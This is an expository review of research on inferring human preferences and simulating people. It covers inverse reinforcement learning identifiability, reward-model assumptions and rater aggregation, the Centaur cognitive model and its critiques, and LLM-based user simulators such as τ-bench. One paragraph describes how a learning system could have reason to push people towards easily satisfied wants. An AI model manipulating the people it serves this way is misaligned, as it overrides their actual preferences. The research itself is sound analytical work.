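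Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a person's reward function from their actions by assuming noisy rationality, meaning that the person's mistakes are random. But human mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would have to conclude that the digits were related to people's tastes.

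### One behaviour, opposite goals

A natural remedy is to infer people's biases and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. The argument then proceeds in steps:

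1. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly the observed actions.
2. For every possible reward function, some planner does this. One such planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed actions whatever the person wants.
3. If planner p with reward R fits, so does the reversed planner −p with the opposite reward −R. For any goal, the reversed planner does what p would do for the opposite goal, so the two reversals cancel out.
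4. Since the behaviour fits all these pairs, the observer needs another way to choose. Occam's razor recommends the simplest explanation, which here means the pair that the shortest computer program can generate.
5. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore does not favour a person who pursues a goal well over one who pursues the opposite goal perversely.
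6. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. One describes a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another describes a person whose only wish at each moment is to do whatever they are about to do.

The last step holds because any program that generates a pair that fits the behaviour can also generate the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, and the absurd pairs are only slightly more complex. The researchers argue that a sensible pair has to contain much more information, such as the strength of each bias and a standard for what counts as a mistake. That standard differs between cultures and can differ for one person on different occasions.

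The researchers prove the results about opposite and absurd pairs, assuming a programming language that can express the reversals briefly. They only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments. But the problem of opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture, and it remains even if the measure of simplicity includes a program's running time.

In physics, a similar ambiguity might be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, either can be used to make them. An assistant, however, has to act on the goal it infers. If it wrongly infers the opposite goal, it will work against the person even though its model predicts their behaviour perfectly.

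### A hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Of the 990 two-card hands Bob could have, only the other two tens would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and let him have the money, but she calls, which means the better hand wins.

Calling makes sense for either of two goals Alice may have, which are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money, and the cards make it very unlikely that Bob has the two tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and his confidence suggests that he does have the tens.

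More evidence could distinguish between these two explanations. If Alice glimpsed Bob's cards, saw that she was ahead and still folded, she would seem not to want the money. But she might also want the money and systematically do the opposite of what would get it. Rejecting that explanation, however silly it seems, requires an assumption about how people pursue their goals that cannot be inferred from her behaviour.

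The researchers also consider examining how Alice decides. If she were a computer program, one version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when that chance was above one half. The other might estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was below one half. The code would reveal her goal if the quantity in it really represented her chance of winning, but nobody has labelled the quantities in a human brain.

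The ambiguity also matters when a system can influence the people it learns from. An advertising system might show people a manipulative advert, see them buy the product and infer that they like it. The purchases could mean that people got what they wanted, or that the advert led them to act against their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system which gives some weight to the first explanation may have reason to push people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

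### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious objection that nobody believes in a person who wants the opposite of everything they work for. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Preferences can therefore still be knowable under the argument, but any method of inferring them needs assumptions that its designers cannot get from behaviour alone.

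Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It excludes the reversed planner, but it treats every systematic mistake as a preference. Ho and Griffiths discuss a more realistic alternative called resource rationality, in which people maximise expected value given their cognitive limits and the effort of thinking. Under this assumption, an employee who kept the default contribution to avoid an afternoon of comparing funds might count as reasonable without being content with the rate. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could apply this approach in general. They also object that explaining biases as solutions to the problems our ancestors faced would assume that people's goals match what evolution selects for.

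Researchers can instead learn the biases from choices where they already have a good idea of the goal. Ho and Griffiths describe a study of more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. One theory it tested, prospect theory, makes the probability of choosing a gamble proportional to

exp(Σ π(p_i) · u(x_i))

Here p_i is the probability of winning or losing the amount x_i, u gives the amount's subjective value, and π converts the probability into the weight people give it. Neural networks learned the shapes of these functions from the data. Trained on all the data, a network with no built-in theory predicted choices better than any existing psychological theory, but a mixture of classic theories matched it and needed far less data. This approach suits gambles because it is safe to assume that people want more money, but there is no equally safe assumption about how cautious or detailed an assistant's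 answer should be.

Learning people's biases has proved difficult in more complex tasks. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases and goals in two separate steps and met significant practical problems, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

Statements and comparisons are another kind of evidence, which reward models depend on. They are also behaviour, so they are also consistent with a person who wants the opposite and always misreports it. To rule this out, we have to assume that raters answer more or less sincerely, which is easier to accept than assuming that people act rationally throughout their lives. But sincerity does not settle every case, since the pension savers may have answered the survey honestly even though their answers conflicted with what they did.

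### What unlimited data leave open

Even if people were noisily rational, their choices would not always reveal their reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an observer still could not determine about the reward function with unlimited data and the right assumption about how people choose.

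| Evidence | What can remain open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length | Rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs from the start | Rewards for events that cannot come up, and payments that change every run's total equally |
| Comparisons without errors | How much better one outcome is than another |
| Actions of a noisily rational person | Payments that cancel out over time, and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |
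| Actions of a person who always chooses optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0 points to one person, and 3, 1 and 0 to another. If neither ever errs, both always rank the outcomes A, B, C. Yet the first would rather have B for certain than an even chance of A or C, which is worth 1.5 points on average, and the second would rather gamble. If both are noisily rational with β = 1, the first chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent, so their errors reveal the difference. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula and there are enough repeated comparisons to measure the percentages.

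In a fixed environment, most of these ambiguities are harmless because every remaining reward function leads to the same best behaviour. The ambiguity left by error-free comparisons is an exception, as the gamble shows. Other ambiguities can matter when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Its average reward is 1 point if X and Y are each worth 1, but also if X is worth 10 and Y is worth −8, so we can't tell from a person's actions which reward function is right. If X later becomes 90 per cent likely, the action's average reward is still 1 point under the first function but 8.2 under the second.

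Combining different kinds of evidence can reduce the ambiguity, but Skalse and colleagues find that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities. Watching people in several environments may help more, but it would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a reversed planner with a reversed goal fits people's behavior in every environment.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

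*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the observer's assumption about the chooser is slightly wrong. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank every policy in the same order.

An error in β does no harm, since it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. An error in the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts, can be severe. At a factor of 0.95, a point in the next step is worth 0.95 points now. For example, a reward function might add 950 points when a person enters a room and subtract 1,000 when the person leaves one step later. At 0.95, the two amounts cancel out and do not affect behaviour. At 0.96, they add up to −10 points at the time of entry, which could outweigh any real reason to go in. Larger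 amounts would leave a larger remainder, so even a tiny error in the factor can matter.

In general, an observer who has the discount factor even slightly wrong cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one, and two reward functions that far apart have little in common. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about the probable results of actions. These errors are likely in practice. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, and many psychologists think that people do not discount at a constant rate.

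These worst-case results do not show that typical errors are large. Limiting the search to plausible reward functions might exclude the worst cases, as long as the true reward function remains included. In 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate summarise in their longer paper, wrong assumptions about human biases could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the assumptions became more accurate.

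### Comparing decisions instead of totals

When people compare two clips of an agent at work, most methods assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best decisions available. If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

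regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total still possible at the end)

A rater then prefers clip A to clip B with a probability given by the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

The paper's main example compares two clips of a fast-moving car. In clip A, the car heads from a safe position towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In clip B, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. If a crash scores −50 and a scrape −1, clip A has the higher total, 0 against −1, so under the usual assumption 73 per cent of raters would prefer it. But clip A's regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50, because the driver turned a safe position into a certain crash. Clip B's regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because a scrape was the best possible result. Under the regret model, almost everyone would prefer clip B.

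The choice of model also determines whether a constant added to the reward at every step affects comparisons between equally long clips. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points per step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, but the agent now gains a point per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. In experiments by Knox's team, methods based on total reward did very badly without a workaround for this problem. Adding the constant does change regret, because it changes which decisions are best. Skalse's team instead avoids the problem by letting raters compare clips of different lengths.

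When people compared routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid, regret predicted their choices better than total reward did. It also led to policies that scored higher on the task's true reward. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires raters to understand the environment well enough to recognise the best decision, and proposes a model between regret and total reward. Knox and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit where raters lack expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how they are asked.

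Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the way preferences are collected changes them. In one experiment, some participants saw each route's total reward and others saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the number. Both groups' choices moved towards the measure they saw. Training people to use either measure had a similar effect in the same task. When participants moved on to a new task, only the training in total reward still had a clear effect, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out. Changing the wording of the question had a less consistent effect. Raters' verdicts therefore depend partly on the interface, and the paper compares them to survey answers rather than readings of a stable underlying preference.

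This dispute matters less when raters compare two complete replies to the same prompt. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), both models predict the same preferences between clips that start in the same place and run to the end of the task, provided actions have predictable results. The difference could matter when raters see only part of a long task, such as one stage of a coding agent's work.

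### What one pooled score hides

A reward model usually learns from many raters. Suppose that 100 people compare two answers about a medicine. Answer A is shorter, and answer B adds a warning about drinking alcohol. The 60 raters who don't drink choose A, and the 40 who drink choose B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points.

A's lead would be the same if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each had a 60 per cent chance of choosing A, so it does not show whether the raters disagree or are merely unsure. The records may not show this either if each pair goes to only one rater. The lead also does not reflect the stakes, which are a few seconds of reading for the majority and a health risk for the minority. An assistant that simply maximised the score would always omit the warning, but it would always include it if the raters were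 40 non-drinkers and 60 drinkers.

With three answers, a pooled score can fail to represent any majority. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair has a clear winner.

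Raters' judgements can also change when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they considered desirable. A pooled score mixes such choices with ordinary preferences.

Several methods keep disagreement visible. Some reward models take information about the user or group as input. In the medicine example, such a model could score A higher for non-drinkers and B higher for drinkers. Others learn a mixture of reward functions whose weights depend on the context. Still others use Bayesian methods, which can represent uncertainty about preferences instead of only a best guess. SteerLM divides quality into several attributes, so developers can see and adjust the trade-offs between them.

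With these methods, someone must still decide what the assistant should do when it does not know which kind of user it has. It could ask the user or include the warning for everyone. Including the warning takes a few seconds of most users' time and protects the rest, but a developer can judge that tradeoff only if the model represents the two groups separately.

### Accuracy on recent tests

Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models on the HH-RLHF comparisons. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It is not the percentage of pairs a model ranks correctly. Every model scored below 0.74 when given only the text. The researchers then added four explicit features of each response: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. All the models improved, and the best, DeBERTa-v3-Large,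 reached 0.84.

DeBERTa is much smaller than current chat models, so these results are weak evidence about the best judges now available. The improvement is also hard to interpret. Raters may value a suitable length or a well-placed refusal for good reasons, or they may favour responses that merely look thorough or polite. A model that learned either tendency would predict their choices better.

Disagreement among raters limits how accurately a model can predict their preferences. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the same response in every pair, a model that always identifies the majority's choice will still match a randomly chosen rater only 70 per cent of the time. A model's accuracy therefore means little without knowing how often people agree with one another on the same pairs. Oprea and Bâra describe a growing view among researchers that tests of a reward model should cover the quality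 of the assistants it helps to train as well as its accuracy on such pairs.

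## Predicting a person's next choice and producing human-like behaviour

A reward model scores one response at a time, so testing its accuracy on single comparisons is at least similar to how it is used. A model that plays a person has to make many choices in a row. Predictive performance is how well such a model forecasts a person's next choice from that person's actual past choices. Generative performance is how human-like its behaviour is when it acts on its own past choices. An agent that trains with a stand-in interacts only with this generated behaviour, but fitting a model by negative log-likelihood directly improves only its predictions. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as with the plain Hanabi clone, which predicted best and scored worst.

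### A rule that predicts well and plays badly

Suppose a person plays 100 trials with two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine 2 pays out 20 per cent, but these rates swap after trial 50. The person starts with machine 1, has five poor trials after the swap, then switches to machine 2 and stays with it until the end. The person changes machine in only one of the 99 transitions between trials.

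Now take a rule that repeats the last choice with probability 0.99 and ignores the payouts. If we always predict its more likely option, it gets 98 of the 99 transitions right. Its average error is

[98 · (−ln 0.99) + (−ln 0.01)] / 99 = (0.98 + 4.61) / 99 ≈ 0.06

Guessing would give an error of 0.69. The one switch accounts for 82 per cent of the rule's total error, but the average error stays low because the total is divided by 99 transitions.

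When the rule plays by itself, it switches about once per game on average, as the person did. But it is equally likely to switch at any point, and in 37 per cent of games it never switches. If the rule picks its first machine at random, it collects 50 payouts on average, while someone who plays like this person can expect 77. If an AI agent controlled the payouts, as the AI manager did in the shared-resource game, and trained with this rule as a stand-in for a person, it would learn that payouts have no effect on what people do.

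In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a repetition rule of this kind, taken from earlier work by Palminteri and co-authors, to explain why good predictions are not enough for a simulated study participant. They wanted to test the model Centaur.

### Building Centaur

Most models in cognitive science cover one kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), set out to build a single model that could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments.

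The researchers turned each participant's session into a text that gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, for example, the participant presses C for one slot machine and loses 8 points, then presses B for the other and gets nothing. Other tasks include remembering letters, sorting objects into categories and planning several steps ahead. The team used only experiments that had public data on every trial and could be put into words without losing much information. Most participants came from rich Western countries.

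The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They left the original model unchanged and added a small adapter to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W, the layer with its adapter computes

Y = XW + α · X L₁ L₂

L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables that training adjusts, and α scales the adapter's effect. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 128,000 at the team's chosen width of 8. The adapters increased the whole model's parameter count by 0.15 per cent.

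Only the participants' responses counted towards the training error, so the model did not learn to write instructions. Training took one pass through the data, which lasted about five days on a single processor. Longer training led to overfitting. This is the same behaviour cloning that produced the model cooks, but with far more data and a much larger model.

### Centaur's predictions

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the remaining participants and on experiments it had not seen. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood. These values can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the experiments offer different numbers of possible responses.

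| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

An error of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available.

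To test a new story, the researchers took a task in Psych-101 about spaceships that fly to planets with treasure and replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The test with three slot machines is also a modest change, since Psych-101 includes games with two machines and with more than three. Logical reasoning is a bigger change, because the researchers deliberately kept all such studies out of the training data. Centaur had a lower error than Llama in each of six further experiments on subjects such as moral decisions and economic games, but the difference was not statistically significant in one, a task with a long chain of decisions.

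The comparison with specialised models slightly favoured Centaur. The researchers fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everyone in the training data, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova and colleagues point out. Centaur could adapt to a new person by reading that person's earlier choices. In the three-machine game, the specialised model also had to use parameters fitted to a two-machine game, and its error of 0.98 was only a little better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. The comparison with Llama is more informative here because Llama and Centaur read the same text.

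### Centaur acting on its own choices

Binz's team also had Centaur play three games by itself, with its responses fed back into the text. One was the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and can try the less familiar one or stay with the one that has worked. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and both tried the less familiar machine to a similar degree.

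In the spaceship task, people tend either to plan, using what they know about which ship usually flies to which planet, or to repeat a choice that ended in treasure. Centaur's simulated players included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, as the human group did. Simulated traffic needs the same kind of variety.

In the remaining game, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent. Human participants find the artificial agent harder to predict. Centaur was also less accurate for the artificial agent, correctly predicting 35 per cent of its moves compared with 64 per cent of people's.

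Namazova and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion after testing three tasks.

**Reversal learning.** This was the game with two slot machines from the start of this section, with a swap after trial 50. The choices that the models had to predict came from a formula, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and not from people. The rule keeps an estimate V of each machine's value and updates it after every payout r:

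V ← V + α · (r − V)

It then chooses a machine with probability proportional to exp(β · V). The researchers set α to 0.5, β to 2.5 and the starting values to 0.5. One payout of 1 therefore raises a machine's value to 0.75 and the chance of choosing it again from 50 to 65 per cent.

Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played 32 games by itself, it shifted only weakly, on average, towards the newly better machine. In some games it settled on one machine and never left it, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama shifted more clearly when it played by itself.

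Because the data were synthetic, the prediction scores measure how well Centaur predicts a simple formula and are only weak evidence of how well it predicts people in this task. Earlier experiments had established that people and animals change their choices within several trials of a swap, so Centaur's failure to reverse does not depend on the synthetic data. The Llama in this comparison was the version Meta had trained to follow instructions, which may have helped it play for points.

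In the horizon task, each game begins with four choices that the participant is told to make, followed by one or six free choices. People with six free choices more often try the slot machine that looks worse, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted the choices of six held-out people about as well as a specialised model did. When it played on its own, however, Centaur, unlike people, did not try the worse-looking machine more often when it had more choices left, and its share of good choices did not rise over the game.

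This result is compatible with the simulation by Binz's team, because the two groups measured different things. Binz's team compared average points and the overall amount of exploration, while Namazova's team looked at whether exploration depended on how many choices were left. A simulated player could explore about as much as people do overall and still fail to explore more when it has more choices left in which to use what it learns. That failure would be serious for someone who wanted to use Centaur to design a new version of the experiment, because the horizon task exists to measure how the number of remaining choices affects exploration.

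**Card sorting.** In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, which they have to work out from being told whether each card was right. The rule changes without warning. The test was not in Centaur's training data. A specialised model beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at producing human-like behaviour. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

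Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur did not share some human limits. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test run by Bowers' team, while people commonly manage about seven. The team could also prompt it to give response times of one millisecond. Centaur did not learn the human memory limit even though its training data, Psych-101, includes a test of memory for digits. The response times are a less fair test, because Centaur learned to predict which key people pressed, not how fast they pressed it. When Binz and colleagues estimated response times from Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, the estimates fitted people's times better than those from Llama or the specialised models.

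### Predictions without the task

Centaur's predictions could be good for the wrong reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text that Centaur reads to see how much of it the model needs. They used the four tasks on which it had fitted people best and made three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw, chose and earned.
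- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

Without instructions, or with the misleading ones, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. When only the key presses were left, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses.

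The results show that beating a specialised model is poor evidence that Centaur has understood a task, but it is less clear what Centaur has understood. In one of the tasks, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The record describes each tree and gives the participant's answer, the points it earned and the points the other answer would have earned. A careful human reader could work out most of the task from this, and so could a model.

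The instruction to answer J is also an odd test for a model of people. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant does, not to follow instructions as an assistant should. The participant often presses other keys in the record, so a good forecaster would conclude that this participant is ignoring the instruction.

The result with only key presses is harder to explain away, because the text no longer contains anything about the task. But Liu and Ding report that Centaur did best with the original text on every task, so it makes some use of the text beyond the key presses. They also say that their findings do not invalidate the general approach. Their study covered four tasks and measured only predictions, so it does not test how Centaur behaves when it acts alone.

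In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested the roles of the task description and the history of choices separately. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat those models even when the text described no task, but on other tasks it did worse than them once the history was removed.

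Reliance on history would also help explain Centaur's behaviour in the reversal game. A person's past choices are good evidence of their habits, so a model that predicts people should use them. When Centaur acts alone, its history is its own early choices, which are partly random. If it happens to press one key several times, it may continue as if it were predicting a person who always presses that key. Nobody has yet shown that this is the cause, but it fits the games in which Centaur never switched from its first machine.

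Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's study but had received no answer when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The article also quoted Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study. Burr thought the critics had not refuted the wider programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

A later study by many of the same researchers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to an answer. It tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger dataset and found that it still predicted people better than a model without the psychological training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against simple memorisation of the training tasks, but it does not answer Namazova's team because it again measures prediction.

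Whether Centaur explains anything about the mind is a separate dispute. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, while Centaur's developers have used it to help find a simple theory that people can read.

### How much of human choice is predictable

As in the corridor example, even the best model of people makes some errors. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach with the information it has. Suppose that 100 people see the same two gambles and 80 choose the safer one. A model that knows only the gambles can do no better than give the safer one a probability of 0.8, so its lowest possible error is

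−(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) = 0.50

Economists use the ceiling to calculate a model's completeness, the share of the predictable part of behaviour that the model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a simple prediction such as guessing, which has an error of 0.69 here. The lowest error any model could reach is 0.50, so a model with an error of 0.55 has a completeness of (0.69 − 0.55) / (0.69 − 0.50), or about 74 per cent. This is more informative than the raw error because it compares the model with the best achievable result instead of with zero error. Completeness can also show that a famous theory captures little of what is predictable, even if it beats all its rivals.

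The ceiling on predictive performance depends on what information the model is given. Suppose half of all people always take the safer gamble and the other half always take the riskier one. A model given only the gambles can do no better than assign each option a 50% probability, which gives a log loss of 0.69. A model that is also given one earlier choice by the same person can predict all of that person's other choices without error. If researchers estimated the ceiling without the earlier choice, this second model would appear to exceed it.

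Binz and colleagues estimated noise ceilings for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. Centaur scored far above both ceilings. When the researchers made it predict each choice without seeing the person's earlier ones, its score fell to about half of the estimated ceiling, roughly level with the specialised models.

So in these two experiments, Centaur's advantage over the specialised models came entirely from using the person's earlier choices. This is legitimate, because people differ and a good model should account for those differences. But a stand-in has no real person's history when it starts to act, so it cannot rely on this advantage during training.

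Nobody has a good estimate of the lowest error a model could achieve on most of Psych-101, because in most of the experiments each choice depends on earlier ones and researchers rarely see many people in the same situation. Centaur's average error of 0.44 could be close to that minimum or far from it.

### Language models as study participants

Most researchers who simulate participants instruct an ordinary assistant to answer as a person would, rather than training a model on psychological data. An assistant starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason or handle images, a stage called post-training.

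Binz and colleagues examined how post-training affects a model's predictions of people. Their new dataset, Psych-201, holds about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants and includes more studies of children and of different cultures than Psych-101. They compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions. Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, by 0.11 standard deviations on average for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning.

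These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family of models, the loss from training to follow instructions rose from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The loss was greatest in studies of language and of reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers removes the shortcuts and biases that people show. They also found that overconfidence does not fully explain the loss, because the models' most probable answers matched people's less often after post-training.

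Giving a model information about the person hardly improved its predictions. The researchers preceded each session with an interview containing facts such as the participant's age, nationality and education. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was negligible even in developmental studies, where people of different ages are known to behave differently.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had language models answer as study participants and examined results for whole groups rather than predictions for individuals. They rebuilt 12 published studies, including classic experiments on bargaining and biased judgement, and scored 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported. They tested ten models in four versions each: with no role, with an instruction to act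 as a human participant, with added details such as age and occupation, and with a full life story. Each version of each model produced 6,588 simulated participants.

Their main score is the probability that the human study and the simulation agree about an effect. For each of the two, it uses the probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent:

agreement = h₊ · a₊ + h₋ · a₋ + h₀ · a₀

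Here h stands for the human study and a for the simulation. If the human data make a positive effect 95 per cent likely and no effect 5 per cent likely, and the simulation gives 90 and 10 per cent, agreement is 0.86. If the simulation instead gives 90 per cent to a negative effect and 10 per cent to none, agreement is 0.005.

Average agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, but a quarter of the individual tests scored above 0.9 and almost a third scored below 0.1. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 per cent were less than half or more than twice as large as the human ones. On a scale where 1 means that effect sizes match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated, the best result was 0.29.

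In one classic experiment, people prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble when the options are worded as gains, but prefer the gamble when the same options are worded as losses. The simulated participants often chose the guaranteed outcome under both wordings. In another experiment, students thought their peers were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were. The gap was 1.71 points among real students, but typically 0.63 among simulated ones.

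More detailed roles did not reliably improve agreement. The instruction to act as a human participant slightly lowered average agreement. Adding details such as age raised it by 0.034. Adding a life story made almost no difference on average, because it improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11. A developer who tuned the description until one known effect appeared could therefore reduce agreement on others without noticing.

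Many of the ten models were small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Stronger models have since appeared, but they may not be better participants, because post-training has been making models less like people. Some of these well-known studies may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the scores would overstate how well the models would do on new experiments. However, Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and co-authors titled "Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments".

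Simulating a particular person is harder than simulating a group, because errors about individuals don't cancel out. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models based on specific people, did not yet reproduce those people's views. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) tries to capture individuals by fine-tuning a smaller version of Centaur on people's behaviour across several tasks, and tests the resulting model on people and tasks not in the training data.

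## How closely language models playing users resemble real users

A user simulator has to write the user's whole side of a conversation, including deciding what to mention, when to object and when to stop, whereas a simulated study participant usually picks from a few possible answers. Developers use user simulators to test assistants and increasingly to train them, as Suh and colleagues did.

### One simulated customer

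*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a customer-service test that many later studies build on. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer and an AI agent plays the company's representative.

In one shop task, the simulator has a hidden instruction to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".

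The agent can't see this instruction. It has a policy document and a set of tools for looking up and changing records in the shop's database. After the simulator writes an opening message, the agent either replies or uses a tool. The simulator can't see the tools' output. To help Mei, the agent has to identify her, find her order and look up the prices. It also has to account for the policy's limit of one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle saves Mei $54.04 and the exchange saves her $41.64, so she should choose the return. The simulator ends the conversation with a stop marker when it judges that its goal has been met.

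A program then gives the agent a score of 1 if the only change in the database is the bottle's return, with the refund going to the right credit card, and the agent's messages contain both 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise the agent scores 0. This check takes little compute and works however the conversation went, but it can miss mistakes. For example, an agent could score 1 after returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy.

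Yao and colleagues revised each *τ-bench* customer's instructions until only one final database state was correct. This allows automatic scoring but also makes the simulated customers unusually determined. They stop only when they have what they came for, and *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that they therefore cannot give up on the goal. A real customer might lose patience and keep a product they had meant to send back.

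### Three kinds of match

A simulator matches real users in behaviour if it writes and reacts as people with the same goal do. It matches them in outcomes, which is called outcome calibration, if the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones on the same tasks. A simulator can also follow its scenario, revealing information only when it should and inventing nothing.

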